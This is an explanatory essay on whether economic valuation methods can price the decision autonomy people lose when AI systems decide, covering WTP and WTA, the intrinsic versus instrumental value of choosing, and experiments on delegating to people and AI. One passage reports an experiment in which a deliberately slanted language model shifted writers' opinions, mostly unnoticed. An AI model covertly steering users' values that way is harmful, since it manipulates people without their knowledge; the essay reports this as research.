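# Can economists put a value on the human decision autonomy lost to AI?

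## What is lost when AI decides, and what a price for it would mean

Decision autonomy means making a decision oneself instead of having another person or a machine make it. AI systems now make many decisions that people used to make, such as picking investments, ranking job applicants and assessing borrowers. They often do this well, but a person may still mind having lost the decision. If so, the loss is a cost of the technology, even though it has no market price. Economists have methods for putting money values on things that no one sells, such as clean air or a quiet street, and governments use the results when they assess regulations. Whether these methods can put a credible value on decision autonomy depends a good deal on what the person has lost.

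### Three losses in one loan

Suppose a woman in Lyon wants to borrow €10,000 for a car. She tells an AI assistant to compare lenders, pick one and apply. The lender's software looks at her income and debts and turns her down. Several million other people are seeking loans in much the same way.

When a borrower lets an AI assistant pick her lender, she hands over her own decision. If that is a loss, she bears it. Economists call such a choice a private good, because she can keep it or give it away without changing what anyone else has. This makes the loss fairly easy to study, since a researcher can charge her for keeping the choice, or pay her to give it up, and see what she does.

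The refusal is different, because whether to lend to her was never her decision. A loan officer used to make it, and now a machine does. She bears this loss too, but the lender makes the switch, usually for all its applicants at once. A loan officer's time is a private good, and a lender could sell it to her as an extra. Where no lender does, researchers have no purchases to observe and have to ask people what they would pay. Human review is also partly a public good, because some people who never borrow care whether software decides their neighbours' applications, and a law that guarantees human review serves all of them at once.

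*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a community's shared knowledge when millions of people delegate decisions to AI. A good financial decision needs general knowledge (how interest works, what lenders look for) as well as knowledge of one's own situation. People who work through the decision themselves gain both, and a little of their general knowledge spreads to others. AI advice fitted to their situation lets them skip that work, which benefits them at the time but means they no longer add to what the community knows. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, and past some point more accurate advice makes the community worse off.

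The shared stock of knowledge is a public good: one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others out. Suppose, for illustration, that a million borrowers each gain €20 from using an assistant, but each one's use costs every other borrower €0.00003 because she no longer contributes to that stock. Each borrower then loses about €30 from everyone else's use, so all of them would be about €10 better off if they all stopped. But no one would pay to give up her own assistant, since she would lose the €20 and get nothing back. Anyone who inferred the value of the shared knowledge from what people pay for assistants would therefore put it at zero. A survey about a rule that binds everybody might give a better estimate, but only if respondents understood how the loss comes about.

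It is uncertain how real the danger is. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this hypothesis, stresses that the collapse happens only if people put in much less effort; professional norms, curiosity or institutional rules may keep them working. Acemoglu and colleagues, however, cite evidence that people turned to AI tools for help they used to get on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where activity has fallen.

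Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a larger, collective loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. As firms and governments replace people with AI, both kinds of influence weaken, and those that keep humans in charge are at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the effect. But it raises a problem for valuing the loss in money. What people can pay depends on their income, and in this scenario the human share of income falls, so the sum people could offer to regain control would shrink as they lost more of it.

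### Paying for a right and being paid for it

Economists measure the value of a change by the amount of money that would just offset it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain or keep something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take as compensation for giving something up. *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* (Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith, 2016) defines both in terms of a person's well-being W, which depends on her income Y and the good in question. Its example is health, but the definitions apply equally well to having a human make a loan decision.

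Suppose the borrower's bank decides by software and offers a decision by a loan officer for a fee. She would pay €25 and no more. Her WTP is €25, the sum that makes this true:

W(Y − WTP, human decides) = W(Y, software decides)

Now suppose that the bank has always used loan officers and wants to move her to software, with a payment to make up for it. She would agree for €60 and no less. Her WTA is €60:

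W(Y + WTA, software decides) = W(Y, human decides)

The value has more than doubled, although the person and the two ways of deciding are the same. This need not mean she is confused. Her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand, and people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, which is the usual explanation for the large gaps between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) in actual studies.

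The figure an analyst should use depends on who holds the right to begin with, and European law supplies an example. Under the EU's new consumer credit rules, according to the European Parliament's summary, a borrower can obtain human intervention whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing her creditworthiness. The directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, includes a right to a clear explanation of the assessment. In France, people refused credit after an automated analysis have been able to ask for an explanation and a human re-examination since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the new guarantees were not yet in force in Spain in early October.

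So the woman in Lyon now holds a right to human review. A proposal to abolish it would take something from her, and WTA measures the loss. For a borrower in Madrid that October, the same review would have been something new, and WTP seems the natural measure of what she stood to gain. (EU data protection law already gave her a narrower protection against fully automated decisions.)

But the borrower may not judge a change against the law in force at the time. Whittington and colleagues distinguish the status quo, a person's actual situation, from her reference condition, the situation from which she judges a change. If the Madrid borrower thinks that she already has a right to human review and that her government is merely late in providing it, she will see its arrival as the end of a loss. The fitting question is then how much she would want for going without it. Knetsch (2015), in *The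 Curiously Continuing Saga of Choosing the Measure of Welfare Changes*, likewise holds that WTA is the more accurate measure for most improvements that reduce a loss, as well as for losses themselves. By contrast, a borrower who regards loan officers as a luxury that was bound to disappear will judge their removal from a lower starting point, and the better question for her is how much she would pay to keep them a while longer.

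People affected by the same rule can disagree about what they are entitled to. Whittington and colleagues imagine a government that once promised everyone free piped water. Three quarters of households have given up on the promise and would pay for a connection. The other quarter still regard water as their right and would accept going without it only for a much larger sum. If analysts add the two kinds of answer together, the households that held out count for more per head. If they treat everyone as a buyer, they deny a right that some households may really have. More data would not settle the choice between €25 and €60, because it involves a judgement about entitlement that someone has to make before the survey goes out.

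Economists can estimate either figure in two ways. With stated preference methods, they survey people about what they would choose or pay. With revealed preference methods, they infer a value from what people do when real money, time or wages are at stake. In cost-benefit analysis, they use such values to add up the gains and losses a rule would bring to everyone it affects, then compare the totals.

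### The better outcome and what is left over

Say the borrower would pay up to €35 to pick the lender herself instead of leaving it to the assistant. She may expect to pick a better loan than the assistant would. This is the instrumental value of choosing. Or she may want to pick even if the loan would be equally good whoever picked it, and this is the intrinsic value. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), set the two out in a formula, which in its simplest form is

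gain from choosing oneself = B + d

B is the value of the option she would pick minus the average value of the options her delegate might pick, weighted by how likely she thinks the delegate is to pick each one. The term d is what remains when B is zero.

Suppose she has two loan offers. One would save her €200 compared with borrowing from her current bank, and the other would save her €120. If she decided for herself, she would take the better one. She believes the assistant would pick it three times out of four, so she expects delegating to save her 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 120 = €180. B is therefore 200 − 180 = €20. Since she would pay €35 to choose for herself, d is 35 − 20 = €15.

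This version assumes that a person knows her options and picks the best, so B cannot be negative, but with a capable AI it easily can be. Suppose she knows little about loans and expects to save €170 if she chooses and €190 if the assistant does, so that B is −€20. If d is still €15, her gain from choosing is −€5, and she delegates. Delegating is sensible, but she still gives up something worth €15 to her. People's ready use of AI assistants is therefore poor evidence that they place no value on deciding for themselves.

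Because d is what remains of the payment after subtracting B, any mistake about B ends up in d. If the borrower with the two offers really thinks the assistant would find the better loan only half the time, delegating would save her €160 on average, B would be €40, and the same payment of €35 would imply a d of −€5. She would look like one of those people who would slightly prefer not to make the decision. Freundt and colleagues argue for this reason that ordinary surveys and market data cannot isolate d. Their own experiment, which put the average d at about 5% of the value at stake, used options between which each participant was indifferent.

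Because d compares choosing with delegating, even an accurate estimate of €15 cannot by itself show whether a person enjoys deciding or dislikes having someone else decide. Treating d as a fixed sum is also a simplification, since a person probably doesn't care equally about choosing a phone plan and choosing a mortgage.

The same division applies to decisions that were never hers to make. Part of what she would pay to have a loan officer assess her instead of software is for the better result she hopes for, perhaps because her income is irregular and she thinks a human would understand why. The rest reflects her wish to explain herself to somebody, or not to have a machine judge her at all.

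### Counting the same benefit twice

The division matters most when analysts add a value for autonomy to an estimate of other benefits. Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring lenders to offer human review. Its analysts estimate that review would prevent wrongful refusals worth €3 million a year and discrimination worth €1 million. A survey finds that borrowers would together pay €6 million a year for it. These add up to €10 million.

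That total is almost certainly too high, because borrowers who value human review are probably thinking partly of wrongful refusals and discrimination, which the analysts have already counted. If those account for €4 million of what borrowers would pay, the survey adds only €2 million, and the benefits come to €6 million. Analysts who have already counted errors and discrimination should add only d.

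Analysts should subtract the harm that respondents believed human review would prevent, even if the analysts' own estimate differs. For example, borrowers might overrate loan officers and believe that review would prevent €5 million of harm, when analysts expect it to prevent €4 million. If subtracting the €5 million leaves a d of €1 million, the benefits of review are the €4 million that analysts expect plus that €1 million. A survey can avoid the subtraction by telling respondents that humans and software make equally many mistakes, provided that they believe it. Similarly, if an analysis already counts the hours the assistant saves as a benefit, it should not also lower d because people find comparing loans a nuisance.

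### What a bare right to choose leaves out

All of this treats autonomy as a matter of who makes the decision, but philosophers usually require more. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, and examines it within particular areas of skill, such as medicine or finance. This domain-specific autonomy combines skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the area, with authentic value-formation, the ability to form one's own values and preferences there. A person can lose either ability while keeping every formal right to choose.

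Competence can suffer while the AI is in use. A radiologist learns to recognise when a scanner is giving a bad image, for instance because the patient did not hold their breath. Most AI systems lack such warning signs, so the user cannot tell when to rely on the output. If the borrower's assistant recommends a loan and she presses "accept", she has legally made the decision, but she may have had no way to judge it.

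Competence can also fade over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite interviews in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and how to do their tasks unaided as they relied more on AI. In the formula, this is a fall in B. Someone who has let an assistant handle her money for ten years expects to choose badly without it, so she will pay less to choose for herself. A survey taken then would record a low value for choosing, even though that low value is part of the damage. Buijsman and colleagues do not regard every such loss as a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be no worse off if she writes better code with an assistant than she did without one. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

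Values are also harder to fit into the formula. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote short posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model designed to favor one side. The writers tended to adopt the model's slant, both in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues think such shifts may build up over repeated use. They count this among the most worrying forms of manipulation, because people who don't know their values have changed cannot consider whether they accept the change.

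Willingness to pay and willingness to accept both take a person's preferences as given and measure a change against them, so a borrower cannot use them to price a change in her own preferences. If an AI assistant has gradually taught her to care about the monthly payment and ignore the total cost, she will say she is content with the loans it finds. The value of that change depends on whether it is measured by her old preferences or her new ones, and the definitions of the two measures do not determine which to use.

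## Experiments that price the right to choose for oneself

Laboratory economists take people's preferences as given and ask only how much someone will pay to make a choice herself if choosing brings her no better outcome. In the formula, they are looking for d without B. Their advantage over researchers who study real borrowers is that they set the stakes and pay participants according to their choices, so keeping a decision costs real money. In the experiments below, participants who give up a choice leave it to another person or to chance, not to an AI.

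### Keeping a decision at a cost

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year, Bartling, Fehr and Herz had students in Zurich play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, began with the right to run a project. Whoever ran it chose between two versions and decided how much effort to put in. In most games, one version was better for the principal and the other was better for the second player, the agent. Effort cost points, which the experimenters later exchanged for money, and each unit raised the project's chance of success by one percentage point.

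The principal could hand the project to the agent. She named the lowest effort at which she would let him take over, without knowing what effort he had already chosen. If he had chosen at least her minimum, he ran the project; otherwise she did. It was in her interest to name her true cut-off, the effort at which she would be equally happy keeping the project or handing it over. A simple yes or no from her would have revealed little, because it would have depended on how hard she expected him to work.

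In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points if she ran the project her way and 190 if the agent ran it his way. Failure paid 100 in either case. If she kept the project and chose an effort of 60, which cost her 36 points, she had a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, or 136 on average. An agent with an effort of only 40 would also earn her 136 on average, because he would bear the cost of the effort. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore set the minimum effort she required of the agent at 40. If she set it at 60 instead, she would be indifferent between handing over the project for an average of 154 points and keeping it for an average of 136. She would therefore give up 18 points, worth CHF 1.08 in the experiment, to stay in charge.

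Average earnings don't reflect how people feel about risk, so Bartling and colleagues added a second stage. They turned each principal's decisions into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping the project and one for handing it over at her cut-off. They then showed her the lotteries in random order, without saying where they came from, and asked for the smallest sure sum she would take instead of each. On average, the 69 principals valued the lotteries from handing over the project 16.7% more than those from keeping it. Each principal had treated the two as equally good when the choice also determined whether she kept control, so the difference measures what control was worth to her. It was positive for 83% of principals. In average earnings, as in the example, the difference was only 7.1%, so the premium depends heavily on how it is measured.

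Superstition does not seem to explain the premium, since 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their earnings. The premium roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled all the payoffs. This is important for applying the result elsewhere, because a fixed premium of a franc or two would hardly matter to someone choosing a mortgage.

It is less clear what the principals were paying for. Principals who ran the project affected the agent's earnings as well as their own, and those who gave it up depended on him. They paid less in the games where their interests conflicted most with the agent's, which is the opposite of what one might expect if they wanted power over him. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, asked whether the motive is independence from other people, power over them or self-reliance. The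 distinction matters for the borrower who lets an AI assistant pick her lender. She gives up no power over anyone and may not feel she has submitted to another person's will, but if she wants to rely on herself, she loses as much by delegating to software as she would by delegating to a human broker.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure what they called the control premium. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer to a question or a partner's, and separately estimated how likely each was to be right. They bet on themselves about 65% of the time, although by their own estimates this was the better bet only 56% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Bartling and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the experiment, describe the behaviour as excessive reliance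 on one's own answers. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people delegated too little whether they stood to gain or lose money, and that confidence in their own ability did not explain this.

Both experiments calculate B from participants' own estimates, so a participant who understates her confidence in herself will seem to have a stronger taste for control than she has.

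### Two lotteries of equal worth

Freundt and colleagues make B zero so that they don't have to estimate it. They first look for two lotteries that a participant likes equally well, then find out what she would pay to choose between them herself.

In their laboratory sessions in Fribourg, 1,000 points were worth CHF 5. In every question, Lottery A pays CHF 8 with a probability of 75% and CHF 3 otherwise, an average of CHF 6.75. Lottery B pays CHF 3 or a larger sum with equal probability, and the larger sum changes from one question to the next. Suppose a participant prefers A when the larger sum is CHF 10 and B when it is CHF 13. An algorithm chooses most of the later sums so that each answer reveals as much as possible about where she switches and how consistent she is. After ten questions, it estimates that she switches at CHF 11.50. At that sum, Lottery B pays CHF 7.25 on average, 50 centimes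 more than A, but it is riskier, and she likes the two equally.

In step 2 she learns that one of these two lotteries will determine her pay, and that either she or another participant will pick it. The other participant gets a fixed fee either way, so she has no power over him and no reason to be generous. She then faces ten prices for making the choice herself, some of which may be negative, so that she would receive a bonus for choosing. If she pays 30 centimes to choose but hands over the choice at 40, her d is about 35 centimes, or 5% of CHF 6.75.

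The measure depends on step 1, because any remaining preference between the lotteries would inflate d. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked at the 743 participants who kept the choice, and found that 49.3% picked A and 50.7% picked B. This is weak evidence of indifference, since people with strong but opposite preferences would also split evenly. The researchers also estimated that participants who had answered at least moderately consistently could still have gained only about 1% of the lottery's value by picking the right lottery. This is better evidence, because the gain is too small to explain what they paid.

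The researchers left out 370 people whose answers never revealed a point of indifference. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2026) adds them back and reports that they paid 101 points on average, against 67 for the rest. This is what one would expect if their payments still contained some B. The appendix also reports that, among the more consistent participants, those with less trust in other people's decisions paid slightly more to choose for themselves, even though the delegate's choice should not have mattered to them. The link was weak and appeared for only one of four measures of trust, so it may be due to chance.

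### People who would pay not to choose

Freundt and colleagues recruited 1,422 people online in 2021 and 2022, and the average d among them was 5.0% of the expected value at stake. A smaller group could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of another person.

| | Other person picks | Coin picks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 195 |
| Average value of choosing | 67 points | 33 points |
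| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Average payment to choose, among those who would pay | 184 points | 152 points |
| Average payment not to choose, among those who would pay | 119 points | 123 points |

Participants differed widely around the average of 67 points. Just over half would give up an average of 14% of the expected value to keep the choice, while more than a quarter would give up 9% to avoid it. The median participant would pay only 12 points to keep it, less than 1% of the expected value. In the Fribourg laboratory, the median was zero and the average was 43 points, or about 22 centimes.

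Cost-benefit analysts normally use averages because they want to know the total for everyone affected, but the right average depends on what a rule does. If a rule guarantees people the right to choose for themselves but also lets them delegate, those who dislike choosing lose nothing, so the average benefit is 53.8% of 184 points, or 99 points. If the rule instead forces everyone to choose, the losses of those who dislike it count too, and the average falls to 67. A right to decide can therefore be worth about 50% more than a duty to decide, at least if people don't mind being asked. Freundt and colleagues observed only people who had to say whether they wanted to delegate, and they acknowledge that some might have been happier if someone had chosen for them without asking.

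### A coin in place of a person

Participants would pay only half as much to make a choice themselves when the alternative was a coin flip as when it was another person deciding. The 97 people in the coin group with the most consistent answers would pay an average of 15 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of what people pay may therefore be to keep other people from deciding for them. If so, the value of keeping a decision from an AI depends on whether people see the AI as more like a person or a coin.

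The comparison has some weaknesses. Participants knew the coin's odds but could only guess what another person would do. Freundt and colleagues also ran the coin version more than a year and a half after the others, and without Americans, who had made up almost a quarter of the second online sample.

People may also want to keep the choice because handing over a choice between two lotteries adds another layer of chance to their pay, which they may dislike even if they don't care about autonomy. One can argue that tossing a coin takes away no autonomy, since the person chose to toss it. The 33 points would then reflect an aversion to randomness. If people are equally averse to the uncertainty of a human delegate, only the remaining 34 points, or 2.5% of the expected value, would come from not wanting someone else to decide. But one can also argue that a person who tosses a coin gives up control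 over which lottery she gets, in which case all 67 points may reflect a desire for autonomy. Freundt and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiment which interpretation is right.

The same difficulty applies to the people who paid not to choose, because some of them may just like leaving things to chance. In an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), 29% of participants paid to have a random device choose between lotteries for them, close to the 27% here.

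### Whether only an experiment can isolate the intrinsic part

Freundt and colleagues argue that surveys and market data cannot isolate d because B varies from person to person in ways a researcher cannot see. For example, economists have often attributed the low earnings of the self-employed to a love of independence, but other factors missing from the data could produce the same earnings gap.

This is a good argument against inferring d from ordinary market choices or general questions about attitudes. A woman who says in a survey that freedom of choice is very important to her may enjoy choosing, or she may think she is good at it.

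The experiment isolates d because the participant likes both options equally, and a survey could achieve this too. A researcher could vary the interest rate on one of two loans until a borrower liked both equally, then ask how much she would pay to pick one herself instead of leaving the choice to an assistant. Her answers would involve imaginary money, which has its own problems, but B would be close to zero. Freundt and colleagues say their principle works for any options about which people have well-defined preferences.

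Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options in which they had no personal stake. An overwhelming majority gave answers that implied they valued freedom for its own sake. Rankings like these do not measure that value in money.

Real behaviour can also set a lower limit on d if a researcher knows what people expect. Suppose a borrower believes that the assistant would find her a loan €20 cheaper than the one she would pick, and she picks her own anyway. Choosing for herself must be worth at least €20 to her. As in the quiz experiments, the weakness is that the estimate depends on accurate information about her beliefs.

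The method is much harder to apply to decisions that were never the borrower's to make, such as whether to lend to her. A borrower who needs a car cares whether her loan is approved. A researcher could make the loan so expensive that she no longer cared whether she got it, but then she would hardly care who decided either. Researchers therefore still have to persuade her that humans and software make such decisions equally well.

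### The effort of deciding

Participants had already compared very similar lotteries ten times before they priced the choice between their two, so choosing once more took little thought. Most real decisions take more. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (*When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, 2025) studied how much the thought required matters by giving 674 people on an online platform a series of small investment problems.

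In each problem, participants had $2 to invest and could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out. If they did not pay, they got the option picked by a person called Pat, whose choices had been typical of earlier participants. They never learned what Pat had picked.

One group had already worked through all the problems, and participants who kept control got the option they had picked before. This group left the choice to Pat 31% of the time. Another group saw the problems for the first time and had to pick an option if they wanted control. They left the choice to Pat 55% of the time. Familiarity explains only part of the difference, because people who had picked an option before but had to pick again gave up control 46% of the time. Participants did not seem to be in a hurry, since those who had to choose again spent about as long on the study as those who did not. Dykstra and colleagues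 found the same pattern when a random draw replaced Pat. The share giving up control rose from 21% to 36% when people had to make a fresh choice.

These figures do not isolate d, since participants who kept control also got the investment they preferred. But they show that people can want control and still give it up to avoid thinking. Suppose the borrower values picking her own lender at €15, expects no better loan from doing so, and would pay €30 to avoid comparing the offers. She will let the assistant choose. Researchers are most likely to detect the €15 if they set the price after she has compared the offers.

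Dykstra and colleagues also asked people to guess who would give up control most readily. Respondents expected women to do so 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men, and people without a college degree 7 to 9 points more often than graduates. Neither difference appeared consistently in the actual choices. Officials who guess which groups care least about deciding for themselves could easily be wrong.

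### From small lotteries to larger decisions

If d reflects a lasting feature of a person, it might be related to how she describes herself. Freundt and colleagues compared it with four psychological scales and a standard survey question about freedom and control, and found correlations between 0.01 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the scales measure how much control people think they have, whereas the experiment measures how much they want. This is plausible for some of the scales but less so for one on the desire for control, which includes the statement "I enjoy making my own decisions." People who pay to choose between equally good lotteries might be expected to agree with that statement more strongly than people who pay not to choose. Questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what people do when money is involved, or the experiment may measure something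 specific to choosing between lotteries.

Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, studied general-population samples from nine countries. Within countries, people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference for choosing for themselves. The preference was widespread, but its strength differed greatly between countries, so an estimate from one country may not hold in another.

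The sums in these experiments were tiny. For the online participants, the average of 67 points was worth less than seven pence. The percentages would be more useful for larger decisions, but it is unclear what total they should apply to. Both lotteries guaranteed at least 600 points, so only 750 of the 1,350 points that lottery A paid on average were above the guaranteed minimum. The average value of choosing is 9% of those 750 points, compared with 5% of the full 1,350. The ambiguity is much worse for a real loan. If a borrower wants €10,000 and expects to save €180 by leaving the choice of lender to her assistant, 5% of what is at stake could mean €500, based on the loan, or €9, based on the saving.

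Losing one choice also differs from losing many. Freundt and colleagues note that if autonomy is like other goods, an extra choice is worth less to people who already make plenty of their own decisions. Their participants gave up one choice between two lotteries and kept making all their other decisions. The amount they would pay to keep that choice is probably a poor guide to what a person loses when software takes over most of her financial decisions, and multiplying it by the number of those decisions could greatly understate the loss.

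## Experiments in which the delegate is an AI

A person who won't delegate a decision to an AI may want to make it herself, or she may just think the AI would get it wrong. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people avoid relying on an algorithm that outperforms humans. But these people might be just as reluctant to let another person decide, so their reluctance may not be about the algorithm. Several recent experiments, most with real money at stake, partly separate these explanations.

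### A menu of payments for ceding control

*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) proposed a way to express algorithm aversion in money. Participants could trust their own assessment or cede control to an algorithm, and the researchers varied the payment for ceding it. A participant who cedes control only for an unusually high payment must have a reason to keep it, and the lowest payment she accepts shows how much that reason is worth to her.

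Suppose a participant earns €10 if she correctly forecasts whether a share will rise. She is right 60% of the time, so she earns €6 on average by deciding for herself. An algorithm is right 75% of the time, and a menu lists payments from €6 to €14 that she could receive for a correct forecast by the algorithm. If she cared only about average earnings, she would let the algorithm decide for any payment above €8, since 75% of €8 is also €6. Instead, she does so only once the payment reaches €10. The algorithm would then earn her €7.50 on average, so she seems to be giving up €1.50 to stay in control.

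That €1.50 is d, the intrinsic value of choosing, only if she knows how accurate the algorithm is. If she thinks it is right 60% of the time, she expects to earn €6 either way, and her d is zero. If she thinks it is right only half the time, she expects €5 from the algorithm and €6 from herself, so her d is −€1. In that case she would rather not decide, but distrusts the algorithm too much to let it decide for her. She delegates at €10 in all three cases, so the experimenter can't tell from the menu which value of d is hers.

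Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran their experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance. The information made participants more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment, so doubts about its accuracy probably explained part of their reluctance. But even informed participants used it too little.

A participant who knows the algorithm's record may still overrate her own skill or not fully believe the record, so what remains is not necessarily a taste for control. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Those who thought the AI more accurate were much more likely to delegate to it. If the forecaster starts out thinking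 that the algorithm is right 55% of the time and moves only halfway towards the true 75%, she ends up at 65%. Her d is then 50 cents, but an analyst who assumes that she believes the true figure will report three times as much.

### The same decision, offered to a person and to a machine

An experiment with only an algorithm as delegate cannot show whether people object to the algorithm or to delegating at all. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, added a human delegate. They ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring decisions and one on forecasts. The experiments also differed in the nature and number of decisions. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a person, and their pay depended on their choices.

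Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that the delegates performed better, though they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Dislike of machines is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since it would not explain their reluctance to let a human decide. In both cases, delegating meant giving up the decision. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for decision autonomy. On this view, a company that advertises an algorithm's accuracy will do little to persuade staff who object to losing control.

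This is the best evidence so far that people want to keep decisions from AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. But the experiment does not hold participants' beliefs fixed. A participant who thinks she is an unusually good judge of job applicants will keep the decision from both delegates, and hearing that they beat the typical participant may not change her mind. Her overconfidence would produce the same pattern as a preference for deciding. The comparison between delegates is more reliable than the comparison with deciding for oneself, because a participant's opinion of her own skill affects both of her answers equally. But she may have a higher opinion of the AI than of the person, which could explain why she prefers the AI.

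The hiring task also puts participants in the employer's position, so they stand to lose a decision of their own, like the borrower who lets an assistant pick her lender. The experiment does not measure what a job applicant loses when software rather than a manager assesses her.

### Passing on a moral decision

People may be glad to be rid of unpleasant decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments from Karlsruhe, with 5,639 participants in total, about a choice between two donations. One would provide a mosquito net for one child, and the other vitamin A supplements for seven. Both protect small children from conditions that often kill them. The net was the default, so participants had to switch to help more children. When the choice was real, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

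Participants could decide for themselves or delegate, some only to an AI and others only to another participant. Those who delegated did not learn which charity got the money. The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those offered the AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second experiment, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 18.3% of those offered a person. People who found the decision very difficult delegated much more often than those who found it very easy.

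Hüholt and Szech trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. They told participants nothing about how it worked or how good it was. Its supposed competence mattered a great deal. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 people who delegated to a human said this about the human, while 12 wanted to hand over responsibility.

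Asking people how good they think the AI is, and correcting for their answers, may not solve the problem. In the second experiment, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave the AI 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves that the AI is better when this helps them justify handing over a burdensome decision. The effect is small, but it would bias the correction. Suppose a participant would pay €3 to escape a decision only because she dislikes making it, so her d is −€3. She then convinces herself that the AI's choice would be €2 better than her own. A researcher who accepts her estimate will set B at −€2 and conclude that d is only −€1.

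The second experiment also suggests that surveys using hypothetical choices can understate how much more willing people are to delegate to an AI than to a person. When the decision was hypothetical, people delegated to the AI 5 percentage points more often than to the human. When it was real, the gap was 14 points, because they became more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to the human.

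Delegating was free in these experiments, so the results show how many people preferred to delegate, but not how much the majority who kept the decision valued making it themselves.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) varied how much control people kept. They put 243 participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others would accept or decline. Each participant played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three used the same language model, and players could always act without it.

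When Zhu and colleagues asked participants which kind of help they would choose if they played again, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise earnings. Groups with access to it captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than groups without AI, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues describe a "control premium" that outweighs the appeal of letting the AI do the work.

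People normally pay a premium, and nobody in this experiment paid to keep control. One could try to infer a price from forgone earnings. Access to the delegate raised an individual's gains by an estimated 16% over the human-only average, though this figure is even less certain than the one for groups. But participants did not know they were giving this up. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI bargained better than people do, to avoid biasing participants towards delegating. Those who trusted AI more before the game used it more. One who wanted no help at all gave a reason that concerns B, "I don't trust AI bots". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the AI's ability could explain the result, though they favour algorithm aversion as the simplest account.

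Even someone with no taste for control has an instrumental reason to prefer the adviser. She can follow its suggestions as she would the delegate's decisions, but also change those that look like mistakes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which reports an experiment on setting prices, notes that a recommendation also helps a participant anticipate what a competitor using the same algorithm will do. In the trading game, the chance to make changes may have been worth little, since players who changed the adviser's offers tended to make the trades smaller, which Zhu and colleagues think reduced the gains. But players could reasonably have expected that chance to be useful.

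Participants' use of the adviser and the delegate also differed less than what they said about them. They used the adviser for 55% of their offers when they had it, and the delegate for 49%. If they found giving up control very unpleasant, the gap would probably be wider.

### Paying for an algorithm's help

Beliefs about AI affect what people pay even when no autonomy is at stake. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked participants to forecast share prices and then say how much they would pay to see forecasts from another source before making their final ones. Depending on the group, the source was an algorithm, professional analysts or students. A computer drew a price at random, and participants bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than the amount they had named. It was therefore in their interest to name the most they would pay.

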